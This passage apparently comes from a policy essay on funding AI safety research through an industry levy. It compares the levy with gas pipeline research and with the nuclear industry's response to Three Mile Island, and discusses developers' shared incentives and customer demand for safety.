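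Rapid growth would also help by lowering an AI levy's rate, whereas discounting raised GRI's. If revenue doubled while the research budget stayed the same, the rate would halve. Developers would have less reason to fight a charge that was becoming easier to pay, at least until growth stopped.

AI developers also share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would lead governments to restrict them all. In response to the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear utilities set up and funded two new safety organisations within a year. However, those utilities could not take one another's customers, whereas an AI developer might gain business from a rival's accident if the damage was limited. Developers' shared interest is therefore strongest in preventing accidents large enough to threaten the whole industry.

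AI customers may value safety more than gas buyers valued pipeline research. A bank has good reason to pay extra for a model that will not leak its data or invent figures, and a 0.5 per cent levy would be a small part of that cost. But the bank cannot easily tell whether a developer has reduced the chance of a catastrophe, and most of the benefit would go to other people. Where customers reward safety, a developer may spend more on it but share less about its safety methods, because they help it win business.
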